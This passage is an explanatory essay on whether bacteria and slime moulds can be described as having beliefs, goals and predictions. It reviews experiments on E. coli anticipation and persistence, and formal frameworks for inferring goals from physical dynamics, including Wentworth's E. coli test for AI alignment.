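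Each mental term stands for something chemical. A belief is the presence of an indicator molecule, whose level depends on conditions outside the cell. A desire is DNA, and an intention is the messenger RNA (mRNA) and the enzymes that the cell makes from that DNA. The rules of the model link conditions to results and specify the timing: how long the conditions must hold, how long the result takes to appear, and how long it lasts. A rule for lactose import in this style, with made-up times, would look like this in the two vocabularies:

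| | Chemical version | Intentional version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Molecules that indicate lactose and a lack of glucose are present, and the cell has the lac genes | The cell believes that there is lactose outside and no glucose, and it desires to import lactose |
| Result | The cell contains lac mRNA and permease | The cell intends to import lactose |
| Conditions must hold for | 1 minute | 1 minute |
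| Delay | 2 to 3 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Result lasts for | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

If both indicators appear at noon, the chemical and intentional versions both predict that the cell will be ready to import lactose between 12:03 and 12:04. If the indicators disappear after thirty seconds, both versions predict that nothing will happen. The two versions of the actual model also make the same predictions, because they share their rules and timing values.

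Jonker and colleagues claim that the model gives understanding in nearly intuitive terms without any loss of truth. The model is simpler, but because of the abstraction rather than the mental words. Replacing "believes that there is lactose outside" with "is in state 17" would leave the model just as short, with the same predictions. The same researchers (Jonker, Snoep and colleagues, 2010) later built a similar abstraction without the mental words in *The Living Cell as a Multi-Agent Organisation*. They treated the bacterium as a very small factory and used techniques for simulating how factories are organised.

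The mental vocabulary may still make the rules easier to remember, but it sometimes fits poorly. If an experimenter deletes the lac genes, then under the model the cell no longer wants lactose, though most people would say that it can no longer use it. And because the DNA stays the same from minute to minute, so does the desire, which therefore doesn't help predict what a normal cell will do next.

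"Belief" also allows for error, which the rule does not. The experiments on the burden of making lac proteins used a chemical that switches on the lac genes but is not food. In intentional terms, a cell exposed to this chemical falsely believes that there is lactose outside, whereas in chemical terms a molecule has bound to a repressor and nothing is false. Calling the cell mistaken assumes a purpose, just as calling a cell defective for swimming away from its food does.

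The indicator in the lac operon also tracks only present conditions. In *Frameworks for understanding goal-directed agents*, Seifert, Marzen and colleagues argue that *E. coli* should predict its environment instead of only responding to it, to make the best use of its lactose enzyme. This is a claim about what would be best for the cell, and two groups of experimenters have looked for evidence that the cell does make such predictions.

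### Warmth as a sign of the gut

When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the cell warms up in the mouth and later runs short of oxygen in the gut. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the cell uses the warmth as a sign that oxygen will soon drop. They warmed cultures from 25 to 37 °C while keeping oxygen high, and measured gene activity across the genome.

The warmed cells turned down many of the genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up an enzyme complex that suits low oxygen, although they had plenty of oxygen. Across the genome, the changes after warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the changes after a drop in oxygen (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The changes after a drop in oxygen had a correlation of 0.11 with those after salt-like stress and −0.06 with those after ultraviolet light. So the response to warmth was not just a general reaction to any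 disturbance.

The link between warming and reduced respiration could still have been a side effect of chemistry, if a cell cannot respond to heat without disturbing its respiration. To test this, the team grew *E. coli* in conditions that reversed the natural pattern, with oxygen rising 40 minutes after the temperature rose and falling 40 minutes after it fell. Cells that cut back respiration when they warmed up now did so just before oxygen arrived. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50%. The correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Cells can quickly lose most of the link and still grow well, so it is not a chemical necessity.

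*The cognitive cell* counts this result as evidence that bacteria predict. But the link works in both directions. A drop in oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat, even though the warmth comes first in nature. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, therefore classes it as an association between two signals that does not depend on their order. If we ascribe a belief to the cell, "I am in a gut" fits the data better than "oxygen is about to run out", because it would also give the cell a reason to prepare for heat when oxygen falls.

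Tagkopoulos and colleagues also evolved simulated networks of genes and proteins, in which every reaction was known. In one environment, food became available shortly after either of two signals, but not if both came together. The fittest network evolved to follow this rule because networks whose activity matched the food supply left more copies. Only 11 of its 31 links were essential. One signal triggered production of a protein that both prepared the response and held it back. When the signal ended, the protein broke down quickly, and the response started in time for the food. The network could thus behave as if it expected food without containing any part specifically for prediction. Standard methods for working out a network's structure from its behaviour had mixed success on these networks, much as similar methods had failed on the microprocessor.

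### Lactose before maltose

A clearer test of prediction needs a response that depends on the order of events. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found such a response in how *E. coli* uses sugars. As the cell moves through the digestive tract, it meets lactose before maltose. If evolution has adapted the cell to this order, lactose should switch on the genes for maltose, but maltose should not affect the genes for lactose.

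Mitchell measured the activity of the maltose and lactose genes by attaching them to a fluorescent protein. Lactose switched on the maltose genes to an average of 37% of their highest activity, though the level varied a good deal between genes. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes (the lac operon). A separate measurement of the RNA gave the same pattern.

The pattern could be an accident of wiring, so the team also tested whether it helps the cell. They grew one culture with lactose for three hours and another without it, moved equal numbers of cells to maltose, and compared the sizes of the populations two and a half hours later. The population exposed to lactose was larger, by no more than a few percent. Earlier exposure to maltose did not help cells moved to lactose, and earlier exposure to galactose or sucrose did not help cells moved to maltose. *Biological Prescience* notes that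 the team did not directly measure how much sooner the cells exposed to lactose made the maltose enzymes, so the link between the early gene activity and the better growth is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The team then examined three lines of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose now switched on the maltose genes much less. The cells still grew on maltose and their maltose genes still responded to it, so they had not lost the ability to use it. But they no longer gained an advantage from earlier exposure to lactose. Mitchell compares this to a dog that stops salivating at a bell once food no longer follows. The comparison fits the result but not the process, since a dog learns within its lifetime, whereas here mutants with a weaker link between lactose and the maltose genes replaced their relatives over hundreds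 of generations.

Suppose that making the maltose proteins in advance reduces a cell's growth by one unit and later adds three units if maltose arrives. Preparing early then increases growth on average if maltose follows lactose more than one time in three. If the later gain is only two units, maltose has to follow more than half the time. A longer wait also makes preparation less worthwhile, because it slows growth for longer. In Mitchell's mathematical model, which includes these factors, partial preparation can be best when the gain is only modestly larger than the loss.

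One can therefore read the cell's wiring as a world-model, meaning the assumptions about its surroundings that its behaviour seems to encode. Here the assumption would be that maltose follows lactose often enough to justify the burden of preparing for it. But one cannot tell from the wiring how often that is without also knowing the burden and the benefit. Mitchell did not know these for cells in the gut, so he worked backwards from the observed 37% and a typical wait of three hours to a benefit about 1.7 times the burden. This estimate assumes that the cell's response is the best one, so it cannot be used as evidence that the response is the best one.

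Such links are easier to break in the laboratory than to create. Mitchell exposed cultures to maltose and then to heat every day for three months, but the cells did not evolve to prepare for heat when they met maltose. They became more resistant to heat in general, which is a simpler solution. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that anticipatory regulation did evolve in cultures that alternated between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a poison, for about 850 generations. Evidence of anticipation in *E. coli* is still limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which looked for anticipation among seven carbon sources, counted only two earlier studies that had reported it in the species.

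### Why the environment's history matters

A cell that turns down its respiration in a warm flask with plenty of oxygen seems to be making a mistake. But the response makes sense for a cell whose ancestors passed through guts, which are warm and low in oxygen. A complete model of the cell would predict the response exactly, but it would not show why the response makes sense.

Imagine two cells with identical chemistry that both turn on their maltose genes when they meet lactose. The first cell's ancestors met lactose and then maltose for millions of generations, and those with this response left more descendants. The second cell has just acquired the response through a chance mutation. A mechanistic model of the next hour would be the same for both, but only the first cell has the response because maltose tended to follow lactose. In the second, the response is cross-talk between two pathways,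 and there is little reason to call it a prediction even if maltose does arrive.

Both teams also used the history to choose which signals to test from the huge number of possible pairs, and researchers can use it to predict which links should weaken when they change the sequence of events. But a history is easy to invent after the fact. Tagkopoulos and colleagues conceded that some unknown feature of the wild environment, other than entry into the gut, might have produced the link between heat and oxygen. Their evolution experiment showed that selection can weaken the link, but it provides less evidence about what produced it. The sugar experiments are somewhat more convincing on this point because they separately tested the order of the signals, the choice of sugar and the benefit to the cell.

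### Preparing for several futures at once

Even without advance warning of a change, a population can prepare for it by keeping some of its members in a different state, so that some survive whatever happens. Biologists call this bet-hedging. The standard example in *E. coli* is persistence. When an antibiotic kills most of a culture, a few cells survive without a protective mutation, and the population that grows from them is as sensitive to the antibiotic as the original. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* describes this as one genetically uniform population splitting into groups with different survival strategies.

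In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed single bacteria in narrow channels, added the antibiotic ampicillin, washed it out and waited to see which cells grew again. They then checked the film for what the survivors had been doing before the drug. These survivors, called persisters, are too rare in normal strains to study easily this way, so the team used mutants that produce many more of them.

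In one mutant, the survivors had not been growing at all before the drug was added. Ampicillin mainly kills growing cells, so their dormancy protected them. But it also put them at a disadvantage when cells from an old culture got fresh food, because most cells started growing after about 40 minutes while the dormant ones took about 14 hours. In another mutant, the survivors had been growing about ten times more slowly than their neighbours. The team cautiously suggested that selection may have favoured persisters because they raise a population's chances in a changing environment.

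But not all persisters are dormant before they meet the drug. In *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) filmed more than a million normal *E. coli* cells. They exposed about 380,000 cells from a fast-growing culture to ampicillin, and six survived and multiplied again. All six had been growing before the drug, at about the same rate as the cells that died. When the cells came from an older culture that had stopped growing, most of the ampicillin survivors had been dormant. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, every survivor whose history they could trace had been growing, whichever culture it came from.

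Six cells is a small sample, but the result bears on whether survival reflects a bet. A cell that grows as fast as its neighbours before the drug arrives has not given up any growth as insurance. Its survival seems to depend on what it does afterwards. Umetani and colleagues saw cells survive in several ways, including some that stopped growing and others that changed shape and kept dividing. Bet-hedging remains a plausible account of dormant persisters, because they do give up growth before the drug arrives.

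### How many cells should be dormant?

A simple case illustrates the bet. Suppose each period is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, and cells cannot tell in advance which it will be. Active cells double in a good period and die in a bad one, while dormant cells survive both kinds of period but don't divide. At the start of every period, each cell becomes dormant at random with probability *x*.

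In a good period, a large population grows by a factor of 2(1 − *x*) + *x* = 2 − *x*. In a bad one, it shrinks to a fraction *x* of its size. Because these factors multiply over time, the long-run growth rate per period is the average of their logarithms:

*g*(*x*) = 0.9 ln(2 − *x*) + 0.1 ln *x*.

The slope of this function is zero when 0.9/(2 − *x*) = 0.1/*x*, which gives *x* = 0.2. The best population keeps a fifth of its cells dormant, even though only a tenth of the periods are bad.

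| Dormant fraction | Factor in a good period | Factor in a bad period | Average of the factors | Growth over nine good periods and one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | extinct |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 4.9-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 39.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 19.2-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | no growth |

A population without dormant cells has the highest average factor, but the first bad period wipes it out, so its chance of lasting 20 periods is 12%. A population with 1% of its cells dormant survives, but each bad period shrinks it so much that it does much worse than a population with 20% dormant.

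If bad periods have some other probability *q*, below one half, the same calculation gives a best dormant fraction of 2*q*. An observer who knew the payoffs and assumed that selection had found the best strategy could halve the population's dormant fraction to get its "belief" about the chance of a bad period. Umetani and colleagues give typical surviving fractions of between one in a million and one in a thousand, but halving these would be an unreliable way to infer a belief for real *E. coli*, because dormancy lasts for many generations, antibiotics do not kill every active cell, and not all survivors were dormant to begin with.

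A cell could also try to find out what is coming. In the example, a population that foresaw every bad period would double in good periods and lose nothing in bad ones, so it would grow by a long-run average factor of about 1.87 per period, compared with 1.44 for the best bet-hedger. Foresight would therefore outperform bet-hedging only if the machinery for it reduced this factor by less than about 23%.

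Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler worked out a general theory of this choice in 2005. They compared cells that sense the environment and respond with cells that switch between states at random, and found that random switching can do better when the environment changes rarely, because sensing machinery uses resources all the time but is seldom needed. The best rates of random switching then reflect the statistics of the environment, so the longer a kind of environment usually lasts, the less often cells should leave the state that suits it. Kussell and Leibler also derived a relation between long-run growth and the information that the organism has about its environment. *Bacterial Persistence* (Kussell, Kishony and colleagues, 2005) treated persistence as a case of survival in changing environments.

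### Is the agent the cell or the lineage?

An active cell in the example has on average 1.8 descendants after one period, and a dormant cell has one. If a cell's goal were to have as many descendants as possible on average by the end of the period, it would never be dormant. By that standard, the fifth of cells that are dormant in the best population are making a mistake. Their dormancy makes sense only if the goal is the long-run growth of the lineage, meaning a cell and all its descendants.

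There is good reason to treat the lineage as the agent when explaining why some cells are dormant. The lineage's goal gives the right dormant fraction, 0.2, and no single cell could be "20% dormant" at any one moment. But the lineage has no machinery of its own for sensing anything or switching anything on. Its dormant fraction results from what happens separately in each cell. The chemistry that sets each cell's chance of becoming dormant physically carries the apparent belief about bad times.

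One can avoid some of the difficulty by saying that each cell follows a random strategy on behalf of the genes it shares with its relatives. The cells are genetically identical, so when a dormant cell's active sisters multiply, they pass on the same genes it would have. This makes the cell the agent again, but with a goal far beyond its own survival and next division. Either choice is legitimate for an as-if description, as long as one says what is being maximised and over what time. Someone who thinks agency is literally real has a harder choice, because the unit with the sensible goal is not the unit with the working parts.

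### A slime mould that slows on schedule

The expectations of *E. coli* described so far, if they are expectations, took many generations to form. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* seems to form an expectation within hours. Its plasmodium is a single giant cell with many nuclei, which crawls like an amoeba and has no neurons. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues exposed plasmodia to three spells of bad conditions at regular intervals, then left them in good conditions. According to *A mathematical model for period-memorizing behavior in Physarum plasmodium* (2009), the bad spells were cold and dry, and the intervals ranged from 30 to 90 minutes.

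The plasmodia slowed down during each cold spell. *Cells anticipate periodic events* reports that they slowed down again when the next one would have come, although conditions stayed good. They could not have been responding to present conditions, since nothing outside them changed at that moment. An inherited timer set to one fixed interval cannot explain the slowdown either, because the experimenters chose the interval. It is natural to say that the slime mould expected another cold spell and was wrong, and the standard of error here comes from this individual's past, not its ancestors'.

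The researchers explained the result by the chemical rhythms that run all the time in *Physarum*. According to BioEd Online, they pictured many oscillators with a continuous range of frequencies. In their calculations, such a group can pick up whatever rhythm the experimenter imposes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each cold spell pushes every oscillator halfway towards the start of its cycle, by the shorter route, and that the spells come every 60 minutes. An oscillator with a 60-minute period completes exactly one cycle between spells, so the pushes add up. It begins at most half a cycle from the start, so after three spells it is at most a sixteenth of a cycle away, or less than four minutes. All the 60-minute oscillators therefore reach the start of their cycles at nearly the same time, about an hour after the last spell. An oscillator with a 40-minute period completes one and a half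 cycles between spells, so the pushes partly undo each other. An hour after the last spell, it is still about a third of a cycle from the start. If the plasmodium slows down when many oscillators reach the start together, it will slow down when the next spell is due.

Saying that the slime mould "expects" a spell correctly predicts its response to the first missed one, and is much quicker than using a set of equations. The oscillators also explain how the rhythm later fades and returns. Their periods are never exactly equal, so they drift apart once the spells stop, and the team's calculations show the rhythm fading quickly. The calculations also show that a trace can remain and that a single later pulse can revive the rhythm, as the researchers observed in the slime mould.

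## Can goals and beliefs be worked out from the physical dynamics?

When biologists ascribe a goal or belief to *E. coli*, they usually start with a guess and then test it. They might guess that the cell seeks food, or that it expects maltose after lactose. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), asks whether one could calculate the answer instead. In *Embedded Agency*, he imagines a complete physical model of *E. coli* that covers every gene, reaction, membrane and motor and accurately predicts every experiment. Biologists would still say that the cell takes in information and makes decisions that roughly maximise its fitness in the environment where it evolved. So the model should be enough to work out the cell's world-model and its utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Wentworth asks which equations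 one would have to solve to do this. A professor of computational biology once told him that this was the entire problem of biology.

He asks the same question about financial markets, given all their prices and trades; a human brain, given a complete map of its connections; and a trained neural network, given all its parameters. When he later tried to answer it for markets, he concluded that a market in general has no single utility function and is better described as a committee of agents. There may therefore be no single set of goals to work out. Several metabolic objectives fit *E. coli*, which suggests that this could be true of bacteria too.

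Wentworth also expects the cell to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. One reader objected that "approximates" is too loose here and misleads. Measurements by Mattingly and colleagues partly support this objection. In shallow gradients, the cell loses nearly all the information in the molecules that reach it, although it uses the rest fairly well.

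### Which goal should we ascribe?

*The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* turns the problem into the practical task of putting some *E. coli* under a microscope, zooming in on four or five cells, and trying to satisfy their values. Wentworth argues that someone who wants to satisfy a cell should go by its fixed tendencies, even in a new environment. These tendencies helped the cell's ancestors to reproduce in some environments and may not help in others. He therefore rejects the answer that the cells want to reproduce as fast as possible, because it confuses a cell's values with what natural selection favoured.

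In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the tendencies of *E. coli* do not always match what benefits it. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals that they could not use as food and ignored others that they could. The table compares his findings with what we would expect under each of three possible goals.

| Goal | Attractant the cell cannot use | Nutrient its receptors do not detect |
|---|---|---|
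| Reproduce | no reason to approach | should approach |
| Reach food | no reason to approach | should approach |
| Reach the chemicals its receptors detect | should approach | no reason to approach |
| What Adler found | approaches | does not approach |

The third goal fits best, but it is little more than a list of what the receptors detect, and it doesn't explain why the cell has those receptors. One could also say that the cell's goal is to reach food, but that it falsely believes the useless chemical is food. A cell with that goal and that false belief behaves just like a cell that wants the chemical itself.

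The philosopher Fred Dretske found a similar problem with beliefs. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere they swim towards magnetic north, which also takes them downwards, away from surface water with too much oxygen for them. An experimenter with a bar magnet can draw them up into that water, where they die. The physics is the same whether the magnets are supposed to indicate where there is less oxygen, which they do incorrectly in this case, or only the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly.

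In the discussion of Wentworth's test, one commenter proposed inferring a cell's goals from its chemistry. Researchers would list the effects of every protein, keep those that ten or more proteins produce, and then treat conditions with many causes but few effects as the cell's ultimate goals. By this standard, waste heat would be a strong candidate, because many of the cell's reactions release it. Another suggestion was to let a cell answer questions by swimming up one of two channels on a chip. This would show which chemical the cell approaches, but not whether it wants that chemical or mistakes it for food.

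### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) take a more precise approach in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They start with a "machine", which is anything whose next state depends, perhaps partly by chance, on its present state and an input. An observer then supplies a model of how a hidden world changes and what inputs it produces, along with an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to each state of the machine. A belief here is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the hidden world.

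The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose that the machine is in state *y*, receives the input *s* and moves to state *y*′. Then for every hidden state *h*,

*b*(*h* | *y*′) = *P*(*h*, *s* | *y*) / *P*(*s* | *y*).

On the left is the probability of *h* according to the belief assigned to the new state. On the right, *P*(*s* | *y*) is the probability that the old belief gave to the input *s*, and *P*(*h*, *s* | *y*) is the probability it gave to receiving *s* and the world then being in state *h*. In other words, the belief assigned to the next state must equal the Bayesian update of the belief assigned to the present one. (If the old belief gave the input no chance at all, the new belief can be anything.)

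A simple example is a cell with a two-state molecular switch, which is on after a minute with sugar and off after a minute without. An observer assumes that the presence or absence of sugar stays the same from one minute to the next with probability *r*, and that the cell's belief is about whether the next minute will bring sugar. The interpretation map then gives sugar a probability of *r* when the switch is on and 1 − *r* when it is off.

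If *r* is 0.9 and the switch is on, the cell "expects" sugar with probability 0.9. If sugar comes, the correct probability for the next minute is again 0.9, and the switch stays on. If no sugar comes, the correct probability is 0.1, and the switch turns off, which is the state with that belief. The beliefs also match the correct probabilities if the switch starts off, so the interpretation is consistent. But it would also have been consistent with other values of *r*.

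| Assumed chance that the next minute is like this one (*r*) | Belief in sugar when the switch is on | Belief in sugar when the switch is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first row, a cell that has just met sugar expects more, while in the last row it expects the sugar to stop. The middle row is a trivial interpretation, because the cell has the same belief whatever its state. Every machine, even a stone, has an interpretation like this. An observer can give every state the same belief and assume that the inputs carry no information about the hidden world, so Bayes' rule never requires the belief to change.

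The condition does rule out some interpretations. Suppose the observer says the cell is working out whether it lives in a rich place, where sugar arrives in three minutes out of four, or a poor one, where it arrives in only one out of four. If "on" means a 75% belief in the rich place, another minute of sugar should raise the belief to 90%. But the switch is already on, so the belief stays at 75% and the interpretation fails.

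A machine needs to count to have this belief. Virgo and colleagues describe one that tracks how many more inputs it has received of one kind than of the other. If *k* is the number of minutes with sugar minus the number without, and both places were equally likely at the start, the probability of the rich place is 3^*k*/(1 + 3^*k*). This is 50% when *k* is 0, 75% when it is 1, 90% when it is 2 and 96% when it is 3. Another of their machines counts the two kinds of input separately. An observer can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias when any bias is possible, or as deciding between two possible biases.

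An interpretation depends only on the machine, so the beliefs it assigns to the machine can be consistent but false. This makes it a good fit for *E. coli* in a warm flask full of oxygen, where the cell responds as if it were in a gut. The free energy principle, a theory with roots in neuroscience, also treats a system's internal states as beliefs, but it usually derives the model of the hidden world from the system's real surroundings. This leaves the observer with fewer choices but makes it harder to describe a cell that is wrong about what kind of world it lives in.

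### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) therefore adds actions and rewards. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has to act without seeing the full state of the world. The observer now also specifies the reward for each action in each hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes' rule and the system always takes the best action given its belief, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the system never observes them.

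One example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. This rule is the known best solution to a standard control problem.

The cell's actions narrow down the interpretations of the two-state switch. Suppose the cell makes a sugar-digesting enzyme whenever the switch is on. As with the maltose proteins, suppose that making the enzyme reduces growth by one unit, and that the enzyme adds three units if the sugar comes. The enzyme is then worth making if the chance of sugar is more than one in three. The cell's behaviour is optimal only if *r* is at least two thirds, which rules out the last two rows of the table.

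However, this assumes that the cell benefits from having the enzyme when there is sugar. If the observer instead assumes that the enzyme gives back three units only when *no* sugar comes, the same behaviour is optimal for any *r* up to one third. A cell that expects sugar to continue and wants the enzyme for it therefore behaves the same as a cell that expects sugar to stop and wants the enzyme for times without sugar.

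The second reading is absurd only because we know what the enzyme does. Dekel and Alon measured how the lac proteins affect growth, and measurements like theirs would rule out this reading if the cell's goal is growth. But the biologist would be assuming that goal rather than deriving it from the equations.

### Judging by behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore the system's internal workings and assume that an observer knows how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a belief about what kind of world it is in and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of achieving success at least once in that world.

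Every system has a permissible attribution of goals and beliefs. If success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. If the behaviour is deterministic, there is even an attribution under which it is the *only* optimal behaviour. In this attribution, the system believes that any deviation from what it does would rule out success forever. This fits the behaviour perfectly but does not explain it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which attributions are better or more natural.

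In the basic version of the framework, random behaviour is never the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of non-random behaviours that would do just as well. This matters for *E. coli*, which tumbles at random. But *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle to show that random behaviour can be uniquely best for a system with limited memory. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she turns off with probability one half at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time, her best possible result. *E. coli* also has little memory and cannot steer, so random tumbling may be the best it can do.

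The beliefs an observer attributes to a cell do not always follow the evidence. Suppose a cell's goal is to reach sugar at least once. Its first move reaches sugar 90% of the time and leaves the cell in place X. Otherwise the cell ends up in place Y without reaching sugar. It cannot tell the places apart, and it would need a different second move in each to reach sugar. In X it has already succeeded, so the best plan is to make the move that works in Y. To explain that move, an observer has to say that the cell believes it is in Y, although the evidence favours X by nine to one. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating "value-laden filtering". They also show that ordinary updating works if the observer redefines success so that it can happen only once. The belief that fits the cell's behaviour therefore depends on how the observer states the cell's goal.

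### Agents and devices

One can also use behaviour to ask whether a system is better described as an agent at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two sets of hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that links inputs to responses. An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both sets start out equally likely, then

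*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device),

where each *M* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under that set of hypotheses.

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, but there were still more than a hundred trillion possible rules. There were four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon the triangle might want to reach.

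| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | agent | over 900 to 1 |
| To a balloon that is hard to reach, in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device description was better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, which made the agent description much better. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description was better, but the agent description had little chance of matching it because "avoid walls" was not on the list of goals.

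McGregor and colleagues question whether agents can be separated from other systems in this way, since every behaviour is optimal for some goal. One reply is that a goal such as "do exactly this" takes as long to state as the behaviour itself, so an observer who prefers short descriptions will give it little weight. But Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with relying on length. Adding a program that works out the best action for the goal turns any agent description into a device description, so the device description is longer by at most the length of that program. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

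For *E. coli*'s swimming, a mechanical description and a goal-based one would probably do about equally well, because "run for longer when attractant is increasing" is about as short as "reach attractant". Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case for the same reason. For a neural network that plays the board game Go, the goal-based description is far shorter, because the mechanical one is mostly a huge list of numbers, while the goal is just "it wants to win". A whole-cell model of *E. coli* is also very long, but it predicts far more about the cell than any short goal does.

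### The same behaviour from different goals

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied a more general version of the problem, in which the agent may be bad at getting what it wants. Its behaviour then depends on both its goal and its decision rule, and many pairs lead to the same behaviour. All the pairs in this table predict that *E. coli* runs for longer when attractant is increasing.

| Goal | Decision rule |
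|---|---|
| Reach attractant | do what serves the goal best |
| Avoid attractant | do what serves the goal worst |
| Run for longer when attractant is increasing | do what serves the goal best |
| None | run for longer when attractant is increasing |

More observations of the cell's behaviour cannot distinguish between these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible ones. The observer has to assume something about how well the system pursues its goals. For a bacterium, we can reasonably assume that selection has made it fairly good at doing what helped its ancestors, which rules out the second row. That assumption does not settle whether the goal is the attractant, food or offspring, because the three usually occurred together for its ancestors.

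### Does it help to look inside?

Wentworth replies that arguments like these treat the agent as a black box. Someone with a complete physical model of the agent can use it to work out what the agent would do in situations that never arise. They can also test a suggested goal by finding the internal variables that correspond to it and checking what the system does with them.

Knowing what the cell would do in other situations is not enough, because McGregor and colleagues already give their observer this knowledge and still find many permissible attributions. The internal variables are more useful. Consider again the claim that *E. coli* swims towards a useless chemical because it mistakes it for food. In the pathway from the receptors that detect the chemical to the motors, nothing depends on whether the cell can digest what it has detected. The pathway would therefore work in the same way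 whether the supposed belief was true or false, and nothing in it could correct a mistake. This is a good reason to drop the false belief and say only that the cell approaches the chemical. (The receptor Aer responds to the cell's energy supply, so the answer could be different for the cell as a whole.)

But looking inside can also suggest new goals, such as the methylation loop's apparent purpose of keeping a fixed share of the receptors active. Even a complete view of the mechanism can leave several interpretations open. We know everything about how the two-state switch works, for example, but could still choose *r* freely. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the wider context might settle such choices, for example if evolution selected for one interpretation. If the cell's ancestors usually met sugar for many minutes at a time, a high *r* would make more sense. But a physical model of the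 present cell does not include that history.

### Levels of description that predict themselves

Wentworth also argues that some ways of leaving out detail are better than others. His example is the equations for fluid flow, which replace the motions of individual molecules with the average density and momentum in each small region. These averages, together with some general properties of the fluid, are enough to predict the same averages a moment later. If physicists also tried to track how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is, they would need more statistics to predict it. If they left out the density in some regions, their predictions for the neighbouring regions would fail. On this view, a good level of description is one whose variables can be predicted from their own earlier values. Wentworth expects humans to have such a level and expects it to include wants, and he doubts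 that many other levels would work nearly as well.

The simple model of chemotaxis has a level like this. Combining its equations for activity and methylation gives

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*)[*k* ln 2 × (*a*₀ − *a*) − *s*],

where, as before, *a* is the active fraction of receptors, *a*₀ its resting level, *k* the speed of adaptation and *s* the relative rate at which the concentration is rising. To predict how the activity will change, one needs only its present value and *s*. The number of methyl groups and the concentration itself have dropped out of the equation. This supports Wentworth's idea, because the equation picks out *s* as the fact about the outside world that matters to the cell's activity. Mattingly and colleagues reached the same quantity from the other direction, by asking what information a cell needs in order to climb.

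The equation does not contain a goal. It would be the same for a mutant whose motors responded the opposite way, so that it swam away from attractant. The leaky bucket also meets Wentworth's criterion, since its future water level can be predicted from its present level and the flow from the tap. The same bacteria can meet the criterion at more than one level of description. In a shallow gradient, the density of a large population changes roughly through random spreading and a steady drift towards attractant. This density can be predicted without knowing the activity inside any cell, using the same kind of equation that describes fine dust sinking in water. Wentworth's criterion therefore helps to choose the variables for a description, but it does not show that the description should include wants.

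### From toy machines to a real bacterium

None of these papers works out the goals or beliefs of a real bacterium. Virgo and colleagues interpret a machine with three states and two simple counters, Biehl and Virgo use a standard control problem, and Orseau and colleagues use the triangle on its grid. McGregor and colleagues mainly prove general theorems. The consistency condition is an equation of the kind Wentworth asked for, but an observer can only use it to check an interpretation already proposed. It gives no method for finding one for a model with thousands of variables.

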